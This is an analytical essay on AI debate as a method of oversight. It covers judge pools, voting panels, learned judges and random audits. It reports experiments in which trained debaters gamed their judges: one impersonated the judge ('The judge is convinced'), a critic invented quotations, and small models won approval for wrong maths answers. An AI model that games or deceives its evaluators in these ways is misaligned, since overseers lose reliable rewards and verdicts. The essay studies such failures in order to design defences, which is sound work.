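Judges may not know which answer the AI system would have given by itself, but Recchia and colleagues warn that they may guess, for example when a developer asks people to judge whether a generally competent model is trustworthy. A dishonest debater who defends the answer that judges expect from the AI then starts with an advantage. Selecting a different judge won't remove this advantage, because it is reasonable to trust a system that is usually right, and most judges in the pool will do so.

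### An earlier attempt to defend by chance

Researchers have also tried to defend image classifiers by making random choices and hiding them from attackers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. To prevent this, several teams had the classifier randomly alter each picture or switch off parts of itself. An attacker could know all the possible changes but not which one would be used, much as a debater can know the pool of judges but not which one will be chosen. One team called this gap in the attacker's knowledge "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses".

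Another team's defence resized each picture at random and added a border of random width on each side. The team attacked its own defence with a small set of fixed resizings and borders, and the classifier still labelled 32.8% of the pictures correctly. They dismissed an attack covering many more combinations as computationally impossible.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, carried out such an attack by aiming at the average. Write t for the random change and f(t(x)) for the classifier's confidence in the attacker's chosen label after that change to picture x. The attacker looks for small alterations to x that increase

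E[f(t(x))],

the expected confidence over all the random changes. This is the pool average again, with resizings in place of judges. The attacker can't compute it exactly, but can estimate it at each step from a few random draws. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the picture fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Against a classifier that randomly switched off some of its neurons, averaging ten draws per step was enough to bring accuracy down to zero.

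The inventors' own attack had failed because it fitted a handful of random patterns too closely. Developers could get a similarly misleading result by testing a pool of judges against debaters who had never trained on that pool. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to rely on five warning signs to detect such false security, and that a defence can pass these checks and still be weak.

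Averaging doesn't defeat every random defence. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) reports that an averaging attack did not change the performance of a model that randomly perturbed its input. An averaging attack needs a change to the input that works on most random draws, and such a change may not exist. Similarly, in the earlier example with three types of judge, Alice had no argument that won most of her debates.

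Debaters may do worse than these attackers for two reasons. The attackers could calculate how each pixel affected the classifier, while debaters in training see only verdicts. The attackers also faced the same classifier after every random change, so a picture that fooled it after one resizing was likely to fool it after another. Human judges may differ from each other more than the classifier's responses did from one resizing to the next. But a debater doesn't need to fool every judge, since any style that raises q by a few points will earn it more reward.

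### Relying on the opponent

The image attackers had nobody arguing against them, whereas a debater who wins with jargon has an opponent who earns reward by making jargon lose. Say Alice's jargon wins 55% of debates if Bob ignores it. If Bob can restate her argument in plain words and ask what is left of it, and this cuts her win rate to 45%, training will steer her back to plain speech. A pool-wide weakness therefore lasts only if it survives the best reply to it. If Alice uses m and Bob replies with m′, she should choose m to maximise

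min over m′ of q(m, m′),

her pool average against Bob's best reply. Liu and colleagues measured something closer to the 55% than the 45%, because their opponents couldn't adapt.

There is some evidence that hearing the other side helps with shared beliefs. In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question a language model about four problems each, and the model's first answer was correct on three of the four. Half the participants first read an argument for each of the two possible answers. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others did, and they were more accurate on the problems the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison on those problems in advance, so it needs repeating. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference too small to rule out chance. Accepting the model's answer every time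 would have scored 75%.

Exposing a trick may not be enough to get the right verdict. After the judges in the detective debates gave their verdicts, they were asked whether either side had used biased reasoning, and which. About 30% of those who read a rewritten debate correctly named the rewritten side. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other readers. (Their votes may also have influenced their answers, since someone who has just voted against a speaker is more likely to call that speaker biased.) But they identified the culprit about as often as the others did, 52% of the time compared with 51%. Discounting a speaker for using rhetoric only helps when that speaker is wrong, and in this experiment the rewritten side was right half the time.

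Dishonest debaters can also make accusations. Nearly half of the people who read an unaltered debate reported biased reasoning. Judges who are this quick to see bias might also believe Bob when he falsely accuses Alice of hiding behind jargon. To benefit from honest accusations without rewarding false ones, judges have to be able to tell them apart.

### Letting a debater overrule some answers

Another response is to accept that the pool will make some mistakes and design the debate to withstand them. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed such a design in 2025. In it, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. The argument breaks down into smaller questions, some of which people answer. Their answers can vary by chance, as they would if a randomly drawn judge answered each question. Asking more people averages out that variation, but it doesn't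 help with a question that most people get wrong.

The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that no one knows which ones. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of the total. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he replaces the human answer with whatever answer he likes.

Suppose ε is 1%. If Alice's case for a false statement relies on human mistakes, her case fails, because those mistakes make up at most 1% of questions and Bob can put them all in his set. Suppose instead that the statement is true and Alice has three independent arguments for it, each resting on a different kind of question that makes up 0.5% of the total. Bob can overrule only two of them, so Alice wins with the third. With perfect debaters, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive any errors on up to 1% of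 questions.

The rule also makes Alice lose some debates in which she is right. If she had only two such arguments, Bob could overrule both. When a statement depends on one narrow matter, such as how much wind a particular bridge design allows for, every relevant question may fall within his 1%. The rule therefore works best for statements supported by several independent kinds of evidence.

Bob's set is far too large to write down, so the researchers suggest saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, one question at a time, whether it would overrule the human answer. Developers reset the copy after each question so that it can't adjust its replies based on earlier questions. They can also test it on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many human answers.

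But the fraction of questions that people get wrong depends on which questions are counted, and the researchers warn that this choice matters a great deal. Developers could count the questions people ordinarily face or the ones trained debaters put to them. Debaters who benefit from human mistakes will steer towards questions that people get wrong, so the two sets may have little in common. People who err on 1% of ordinary questions might err on half of those that come up in debates.

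If developers calculate Bob's 1% from ordinary questions, it may cover all the strange questions that debaters favour, and he can then overrule everything Alice says, true or false. If they calculate it from the questions in real debates, 1% is far too small to cover the judges' mistakes. Drawing judges at random doesn't help, because it only changes who answers, and the debaters still choose what to ask. Developers can at least see which questions their trained debaters raise, and could find out how often ordinary judges get them wrong by paying experts to spend much longer on a sample.

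## Whether panels and more varied pools help

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as a remedy for bias. This protects honest debaters from an error that only a minority of the pool makes. But if most of the pool makes the error, a panel is more likely than a single judge to get the debate wrong.

### What a vote does to the pool average

Suppose Alice has defended a wrong answer, the debate is over, and a judge drawn from the pool would rule for her with probability q. Developers draw n judges separately from a large pool, where n is odd, and the judges vote without talking to each other. Each judge then votes for Alice with probability q, however the others vote. She wins the majority with probability

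Σ C(n, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. For three judges this comes to 3q² − 2q³.

| Pool average for the dishonest debater | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 45% | 42.5% | 37.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% |

If q is exactly 50%, the size of the panel makes no difference. Otherwise, a larger panel makes the likelier verdict even more likely. The Marquis de Condorcet published a version of this result in 1785. People usually cite it as a reason to trust large juries, but it is an equally good reason to distrust them when most jurors are wrong.

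The usual theory assumes that jurors' errors are independent of each other once we know the right answer. *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper about collective verdicts that someone may have captured, points out that this assumption is why each additional vote to convict counts as more evidence of guilt. Drawing judges at random doesn't make their errors independent in AI debate, because everyone on the panel reads the same debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the honest debater could have made better use of the story's evidence in 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* likewise attributes most wrong verdicts to the honest debater, who usually chose poor quotations. Adding judges doesn't solve this problem, because none of them can take account of a passage that nobody quoted. A panel is much better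 at correcting inattention, since the other judges can outvote one who misread a speech.

Panels also change what debaters learn in training. Alice's chance of winning a majority rises with q, so the arguments that work best on single random judges also work best on random panels, but the size of the reward differs. Suppose jargon raises q from 50% to 55%. With nine judges, Alice's win rate rises from 50% to 62.1%. By the formula used earlier for jargon, about 260 debates in each style would be enough to detect the difference, compared with 1,560 with single judges, although the 260 debates use more votes in total. A trick that raises q from 10% to 14% raises her win rate with nine judges only from 0.1% to 0.4%. Panels therefore make tricks that work on about half of judges easier to discover, and tricks that work on few judges harder to discover.

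Developers can avoid this by rewarding each debater with its share of the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did with the eight votes of their model judge. The expected reward is then q for a panel of any size. More judges make the reward less noisy, but they no longer keep a minority's errors from affecting it.

### Arguments aimed at a majority

A debater doesn't have to persuade everyone to win a vote. Take a pool with three equally common types of judge, and suppose Alice has an argument that wins 80% of the time with types A and B and never with type C. Her pool average is

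(0.8 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 53.3%.

In the earlier example with three types, her general argument won 45% of the time, and her arguments tailored to a single type won 40%. This new argument wins 53.3% of the time with a single judge, even though she doesn't know who is judging. It might be a claim that a safety report is a cover-up, which appeals to people who distrust officials and annoys everybody else. A random panel of three raises her chance of winning to 55.0%, and a panel of nine raises it to 58.2%.

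Putting one judge of each type on every panel makes the problem worse when an argument appeals to two of the three types, as Alice's does. On such a panel, she wins whenever the type A and type B judges both vote for her, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. A random panel of three sometimes includes two or three judges of type C, and she then always loses. Balanced panels work better than random ones against an argument that appeals to only one type. An argument that wins a type A judge's vote 80% of the time and any other judge's vote 20% of the time wins 35.2% of debates before a random panel of three and 29.6% before a balanced one.

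If the rules required a unanimous vote, Alice could never win before a balanced panel with this argument, because the type C judge would not vote for her. But honest debaters often fail to convince everyone too, so developers would need a rule for split panels. They could give neither debater a reward, which wastes the debate, or draw another panel, which requires more judging.

Even a unanimous verdict isn't always reassuring. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, is known for a rule that a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that the reasoning behind this rule applies to any group of judges that someone could capture. In AI debate, a unanimous vote for Alice could mean that her evidence was overwhelming or that she had found an argument that fools everyone, and there is no way to tell which from the vote count alone.

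### Voting and discussion in practice

The fullest test of panels in debate comes from the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, who collected judgments from 507 people. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. In one debate, they disagreed about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Each debater made three speeches of up to 100 words.

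For their voting results, Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate separately and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three, without convening any panels. They counted how often the majority was right before and after the debate. They also separated the groups in which most members began with a true belief about the general topic (say, that supersonic aircraft exist) from those in which most began with a false one.

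| What most of the group believed at first | Majority right before the debate | Majority right after the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Something false | 19.4% | 41.7% |
| All groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |

The overall improvement of 19.4 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and larger than the 16.3 points that single judges gained in the main experiment. But most of it came from reading the debate. Among the 216 people in these groups, 19.9% switched to the right answer and 6.9% switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points. When q is near 50%, the formula for three judges multiplies any change in q by about 1.5, so we would expect a group gain of 19.5 points. (The close match is partly luck, because q must have varied from debate to debate.)

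The same arithmetic explains why the groups that started with a false belief were still wrong more often than right. Debate helped their members, but not enough to bring most of them to the correct answer.

Carro and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the votes of judges who were more confident after the debate. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people. But the gain was again 19.4 points, and the weighted vote ended up right in only two more of the 72 groups than the simple vote, which is too small a difference to recommend weighting.

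Discussion barely changed people's accuracy. In a separate experiment, 127 people read a debate, gave an answer, and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100.

#### Panels of language models

For the panels of models, Carro and colleagues used prompts to give each judge a true or a false belief about the topic. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Varied panels used five models from three companies and gave each judge a different persona, with traits such as a religion and a political affiliation.

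Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any method:

| Method | Three judges | Seven judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple vote, uniform panel | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Confidence-weighted vote, uniform panel | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Discussion, uniform panel | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Discussion, varied panel | 63.1% | 64.3% |

This is weak evidence about randomly drawn panels, because Carro and colleagues chose the majorities themselves. Most judges held the true belief in half the panels and the false one in the other half, always by a margin of one judge (two to one or four to three). Under a simple vote, three-judge panels were right 95.5% of the time when the majority had the true belief and 12.1% when it had the false one. These were bound to average near 50%, and adding judges in the same proportions couldn't change that much. A larger panel drawn at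 random is more likely to have the same majority as the pool, but this design couldn't measure that effect.

Discussion raised the accuracy of varied seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, a significant improvement. The accuracy of uniform seven-judge panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of panel was significant. Three-judge panels showed a similar but weaker pattern, which could also be chance.

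Judges in uniform panels tended to give in to the majority, and did so more often when they were right. In seven-judge uniform panels, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In varied panels the pattern reversed, with judges in the minority abandoning a right answer 11.1% of the time and correcting a wrong one 27.8% of the time. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of conformity, called bandwagon bias, in groups of model judges, along with biases towards an answer's position, its length and its display of step-by-step reasoning.

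Requiring the judges to agree lowered accuracy, which fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion in uniform panels of three. Panels failed to agree 4.1% of the time, and Carro and colleagues counted those cases as wrong, which may account for much of the fall.

Game theory offers one reason why jurors with opposing leanings could be useful in a discussion. *A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017) models two jurors who each insist on a verdict until one concedes. As the juror who favours conviction becomes more biased, he argues harder, and the pair wrongly acquits less often. The model assumes that each juror has information the other lacks. Judges who have all read the same debate may have little to tell each other unless they noticed different things in it.

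Carro and colleagues describe their panel results as preliminary. The varied panels differed from the uniform ones in both models and personas, so either could have produced the improvement. The researchers didn't test voting in varied panels, the combination closest to a random panel from a mixed pool. The debaters weren't trained against these judges. They argued for whichever statement they were assigned and didn't look for the claims or tricks that would work best on a majority.

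### The case for juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. In a recursive debate, such as the UK AI Security Institute's design, the debaters break a large claim into smaller ones for people to judge. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a jury with varied members could reduce this danger. It also predicts that enlarging a jury will not remove a bias its members share.

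A jury can increase debaters' reward for steering towards claims that people get wrong. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a dishonest debater can choose among 100 small claims. It would convince 20% of the pool on each of 99 claims and 70% on the remaining one.

| | One judge | Nine judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest debater's wins on a claim chosen at random | 20.5% | 2.8% |
| Dishonest debater's wins on the claim it would choose | 70% | 90.1% |

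A developer who tested the jury on randomly chosen claims would conclude that it had removed almost all the errors. But a trained debater would choose the one bad claim, where the jury makes the debater more likely to win. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to measure how juries do on the worst claims a debater can reach. The experiments with people and models measured only average performance.

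A jury helps in the worst case only if the debater can't find a claim that most of the pool would get wrong. Adding different kinds of judges to the pool might achieve this, but drawing a larger jury from the same pool can't. In the example, suppose developers could find enough judges who see through the bad claim that adding them cut the share of the pool it fools from 70% to 40%. The debater's chance of winning with that claim before a jury of nine would then fall from 90.1% to 26.7%.

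Voudouris and colleagues also leave open how to calibrate jurors' confidence, how varied the jury should be, whether jurors should discuss the debate, and whether people and models should serve on the same jury. UK AISI raises similar questions about human supervision in general, including whether to give less weight to raters whose confidence is generally unreliable, or to individual answers that a rater is unsure of.

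Weighting judges' votes by confidence is risky. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, well above the average. But when a single adviser argued without an opponent, people's confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 and their accuracy didn't improve. Models that started with a false belief were usually less confident when they answered correctly. If two judges favour the honest debater with a confidence of 40 each and one favours Alice with a confidence of 90, Alice wins the weighted vote 90 to 80. Training on such votes would reward her for making a few judges very confident, even if most judges favoured her opponent.

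Mixing people and models hasn't shown much benefit so far. Carro and colleagues had 105 people each discuss a debate with two model judges, one that began with the true belief and one that began with the false one. The people's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, which could easily be chance.

### Who should be in the pool

A pool's most important feature is how many of its judges fall for the same argument. In the invented example below, a judge who falls for a trick always votes for the dishonest debater, and any other judge votes for the honest one.

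| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall for jargon | 60% | 30% |
| Fall for misleading statistics | 0% | 30% |
| Fall for appeals to pity | 0% | 30% |
| Fall for none of these | 40% | 10% |
| Best single trick against nine judges | 73.3% | 9.9% |

Pool 2 makes much better panels than Pool 1, even though nine in ten of its judges have a weakness, compared with six in ten in Pool 1. This is because no single trick works on more than 30% of Pool 2. The advantage shrinks if a debater can use several tricks at once. A debater who uses two in the same speech persuades 60% of Pool 2 and again wins 73.3% of the time before a panel of nine. Word limits make this harder, as does an honest opponent who can point out the tricks.

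Adding judges who make the same mistakes does almost nothing. If the votes of any two judges have a correlation of r across debates, the average of n votes is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Seven copies of a model whose votes have a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1 independent judges. If r is 0.2, seven judges are worth 3.2, and no number of them is ever worth more than five. Copies of a model with the same prompt should be close to the first case, so developers should count them as roughly one judge when they build a panel. In a pool, they should also limit how often a copy of the same model comes up. If 70% of draws pick one model, a trick that always fools it has a q of at least 70%.

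Different models sometimes disagree. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), six AI judges decided 60 debates between language models on policy questions, and all six agreed in only 38.3% of them. That suggests more variety than six copies of one model would provide. But these questions had no known correct answer, so we can't tell from the disagreements whether the judges made different mistakes or had different opinions.

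Developers also can't rely on labels to make a pool of human judges varied. In the COVID-19 debates run by Rahman and colleagues, sceptics and mainstream judges were right almost equally often. But in the groups of three that Carro and colleagues formed, what most members believed about the topic made a difference of more than 40 percentage points. A pool that mixes ages and political views may still share a false belief about the question being debated. To check how much judges' errors overlap, developers could give them debates with known answers, written by debaters trained to win, and record which judges accept each wrong argument. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time are more useful together if they make mistakes on different debates.

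Experts usually give better individual verdicts, but requiring expertise makes the pool smaller. If only twenty engineers are qualified to judge debates about bridges, debaters will meet each of them often enough in training to learn their habits if a name or a recognisable comment gets through. Panels of nine make this worse, because each engineer then judges nine times as many debates. Engineers who studied the same textbooks may also share blind spots that a physicist or an accident investigator wouldn't have. Selecting only the best judges may help less in debate than elsewhere, because *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that people's accuracy varied less in debate than in consultancy. A mixed panel of experts and informed outsiders could work better, though nobody seems to have tested one in debate. Each extra judge would also add the cost of another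 verdict.

Replacing judges from time to time helps if debaters have learned about individuals, because that knowledge becomes useless when those people leave. It doesn't help against a weakness that the new judges share. If 60% of the pool falls for jargon and developers replace everyone with new people from the same recruitment site, about 60% of the new pool will too. But if they replace half of the susceptible judges with people who see through jargon, only 30% of the pool remains susceptible, and the chance that jargon wins over a majority of nine judges drops from 73.3% to 9.9%. Teaching the same number of existing judges to see through it would work just as well. Either way, the debaters will look for another argument that appeals to most of the pool, so developers would have to keep testing the judges against newly trained debaters.

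## What human judges cost, and what happens when a model stands in for them

Drawing a new person for every debate works only if developers can afford the verdicts, and training needs a lot of them.

### The price of a verdict

Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for about 15 minutes of work. At that rate, 100,000 debates would cost $450,000 with one judge each and $3.15 million with panels of seven. Even with single judges, the debates would take about 25,000 hours of work, or a year of full-time work for about twelve people.

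Bonuses and discarded verdicts would raise the actual cost. About half of the participants earned the 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict, which adds roughly 26 cents per verdict. Liu and colleagues also discarded 31 of 400 submissions because the participant failed a check on the story or read faster than 400 words per minute. Developers who also pay for discarded verdicts would spend $4.88 per usable verdict, before the bonus.

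Replacing judges often costs more than keeping them, because every new judge needs preparation. Liu and colleagues admitted only fluent English speakers with a 100% approval rate on the recruitment site. Participants then completed a questionnaire, a comprehension check and a practice round before the debate that counted. Suppose preparation takes 5 of the 15 minutes (an invented figure). Someone who judges 20 debates instead of one then spends 205 minutes, which lowers the price of a verdict from $4.50 to about $3.08. The debaters get 20 chances to learn that person's habits, but if the judge is concealed, they can't tell that the same person gave all 20 verdicts. Concealment can therefore save money by making it safer to keep experienced judges.

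Harder debates cost more to judge. The judges whom Barnes and colleagues recruited spent about an hour on each debate, so at $18 an hour, 100,000 such debates would cost $1.8 million. If the judges were experts paid $150 an hour, they would cost $15 million. There may also be too few experts at any price. If only twenty engineers could judge the debates, each would have to work 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years full-time. Even small projects can run short of people. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had 154 debates, partly because the availability of participants limited how much data could be collected.

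A language model is far cheaper. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tests the rules of debate by generating many possible debates on each question and checking which ones win. In its 2026 experiments, a model judged about 50,000 debates per question for about $3. At Liu and colleagues' rate, human judges would have cost $225,000, or 75,000 times as much. The model gave a one-word verdict with no reasoning, so a more careful model judge would cost more, but still much less than a person.

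### Training a model to predict human verdicts

The usual way to save this money is a learned judge, which Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael did this on a small scale in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They started with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which made a poor judge for training. It was overconfident, and it agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. They trained it further on human verdicts from two earlier debate studies, which made it more accurate and brought its stated confidence closer to how often it was right.

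Arnesen and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to win debates in front of this judge. The questions were about short stories that the judge couldn't read. In each debate, the side in training wrote two versions of each of its two speeches, so the debate had four possible endings, and the judge gave a verdict on each. Training on both sides of 1,252 questions took about 10,000 verdicts. The researchers did this twice. At $4.50 each, 20,000 verdicts from people would have cost about $90,000.

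#### Why a learned judge brings the problem back

Write L(m) for the probability of a verdict for Alice that the learned judge predicts when she makes the choice m of side, argument and style. If the learned judge predicted the pool perfectly, L(m) would equal the pool average q(m). Alice would then have the same incentives as with hidden judges drawn at random, and her rewards would be less noisy. In practice,

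L(m) = q(m) + e(m),

where e(m) is the learned judge's own error. Training pushes Alice to raise the sum. She can still exploit every weakness that the pool shares, because the learned judge has copied those weaknesses from human verdicts. She can also exploit anything that the learned judge overrates.

For example, suppose Alice can choose among 1,000 styles that all win 50% of the time with human judges. The learned judge is right about them on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The style it rates highest will probably score about 66%. Training will favour that style, although human judges like it no better than the others.

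The learned judge repeats its mistakes in every debate, so developers are again relying on one hidden judge who never changes. They could train several learned judges on different parts of the pool and draw one at random for each debate, but judges that all started from the same language model would probably share many errors.

The errors may also grow during training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers usually collect human verdicts in advance, so the verdicts reflect the model's behaviour less accurately as training changes it. The judge that Arnesen and colleagues used had never been trained on debates by the models it was judging.

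#### A test with a second judge

Testing debaters with a second judge can show whether they have learned the first judge's errors. Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, which they had not trained on human verdicts, judge versions of the debater from different points in training. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For models trained to advise without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51. These advisers had also begun to repeat themselves, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The debaters, by contrast, quoted almost twice as much of the story as before.

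This is good evidence that an opponent makes it harder to win by exploiting one judge's quirks. Judges also became about 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. But both judges were OpenAI models and may have shared weaknesses, and no humans judged the debates. A high correlation also shows only that the versions that did well with one judge did well with the other, so the debaters could still have gained more with the judge they trained against.

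### What training does to model judges

The more recent experiments used ordinary language models as judges, without training them on human verdicts. These judges were under the same pressure as a learned judge, because each stayed fixed while another model learned to get favorable verdicts from it.

In the August 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues first rewarded Alice directly for correct answers to see how well she could do, and she reached 77.3% accuracy. When the judge decided her rewards and she had no critic, she peaked at 72.6%. With a critic, she peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between the first two results.

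Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions in which she pretended to be the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's assessments became shallower, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. In the same experiments, solutions shown to a weaker judge contained lines such as "The judge is convinced". Few people would find that persuasive, so this looks like an error that the model judge makes but a pool of human judges would not.

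A trick like this works on any question. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards for correct answers did. They suggest that a model judge's errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a debater doesn't need to see many questions to learn what a fixed judge will accept.

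Adding a critic, Bob, stopped Alice from impersonating the judge. But when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply to Bob brought her accuracy close to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. In the main experiments, where Bob had a word limit and the judge could reason, Bob mostly quibbled about the wording of the problem or pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped.

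Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of another team, which ran a similar experiment on easier problems at about the same time. In that experiment, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the other team's model could already solve most of the problems before training, and think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning. The two experiments suggest that answers can improve even while the judge is being misled. That may be acceptable if developers only want the first answer, but not if they also act on verdicts in live debates.

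#### Better judges and weaker ones

How badly training fools a judge could depend on the judge's capability or on how far the debater is ahead of it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, tried to separate these explanations by training two very small models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems with no opposing debater. A judge saw each problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer, and its approval was the reward.

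Wang tested 12 pairings of a model with a judge. No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points, although the judges approved more and more answers in every pairing where Wang recorded this. Three of the pairings with the smaller model show how much the judge mattered:

| Judge's size (parameters) | Answers approved, before and after training | Answers correct, before and after training |
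| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 3 billion (Qwen2.5) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion (Qwen2.5) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Many of the wrong answers looked sensible. In one, the larger model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge approved the answer.

When the models were instead rewarded for correct answers, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge had probably limited that model's performance. The smaller model still showed no clear gain.

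Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end (rank correlation −0.69). The size of the gap between model and judge predicted this less well. In a comparison that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge in the pairing with the larger gap in the judge's favour was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to rule out an effect of the gap, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the model it was judging, whereas AI debate is meant for judges that are weaker than the models they judge.

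The judges also failed quickly. Depending on the pairing, training took an average of 13 to 49 steps to move a judge 30% of the way towards approving every wrong answer. At 64 answers per step, that is roughly 800 to 3,200 verdicts. By the earlier calculation, detecting a five-point advantage from jargon in a human pool would take a similar number, about 3,120.

Judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families ended up 37% to 85% of the way towards approving every wrong answer. These differences suggest that a judge drawn at random from several families might be harder to exploit than a single model. Wang didn't test this, because each model trained against only one judge.

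#### Does the critic have to keep learning?

Arcadia Alignment studied the same problem without training any models. The team generated 50 answers to each question, had a weaker model score them as the judge, and calculated what would happen if a debater offered the highest-scoring of several answers. On ten programming questions, choosing from more answers raised the debater's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the critic's most damaging reply, instead of an ordinary one, made no clear difference to accuracy.

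This seems to conflict with what Kenton and colleagues found. In their preliminary experiments, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The results may differ because picking the best of several answers can only select tricks the model already uses occasionally, and an ordinary critic can deal with those. Training can produce new tricks, which a critic that stays the same may fail to expose. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a trained critic may matter only when the debater is under more pressure to win than in these experiments.

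A critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. Elasky and colleagues tested debates on programming and logic problems, again without training. The critic made the judge more accurate in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic recognised wrong answers about as well as the judge did, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

### Auditing a learned judge

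Developers can use a learned judge for most debates and still reward the debaters, on average, according to human verdicts. Let m be the learned judge's verdict, which is 1 if Alice wins and 0 if she loses. Let h be the verdict that a person drawn at random would give. Developers audit each debate with probability a, which means that they pay for h only in that fraction of debates. Alice's reward is m if there is no audit, and

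m + (h − m)/a

if there is one. Her expected reward is then

(1 − a)m + a[m + (h − m)/a] = m + (h − m) = h.

The learned judge's verdict cancels out of Alice's expected reward, which averages q over the pool, just as if a hidden random judge had decided every debate. A trick that works only on the learned judge therefore gains her nothing on average. For this to hold, developers must choose the debates to audit at random and keep the debaters from knowing which ones they are. They must also conceal the auditors, or the debaters could tailor arguments to them.

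#### What the audits cost in noise

Audits are rare, so each one has to count for a lot. If a is 2% and an auditor overturns one of Alice's wins, her reward is 1 − 50 = −49. If the auditor overturns a loss, it is 50. When the learned judge and the human disagree in a fraction d of debates, the audits add

d(1 − a)/a

to the variance of the reward. With d = 10% and a = 2%, this is 0.1 × 0.98/0.02 = 4.9. A human verdict by itself has a variance of at most 0.25, so the total can reach 5.15, which is 20.6 times as much. To measure the average reward equally precisely, developers therefore need about 20.6 times as many debates. Since they audit 2% of them, they need 20.6 × 2% = 41% as many human verdicts as if people had judged everything, not 2%.

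Developers would run about 2.06 million debates and audit 41,200 of them, instead of running 100,000 debates with human judges. At $4.50 a verdict, the human cost falls from $450,000 to about $185,000. This saves money only if the 1.96 million extra debates cost less than about 13 cents each, including the cost of running the learned judge. Arcadia Alignment paid about one cent for each speech, so a debate of three speeches would cost about three cents. But its debaters wrote without private reasoning, and the price doesn't include the computing needed to update a model's weights.

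Auditing fewer debates barely helps. With a = 1%, developers would still need 40.6% as many human verdicts, and they would have to run 40.6 times as many debates. It helps much more to have a learned judge that disagrees with people less often:

| Disagreement between learned judge and human | Debates needed, compared with human judging | Human verdicts needed, compared with human judging |
| --- | --- | --- |
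| 2% | 4.9 times | 9.8% |
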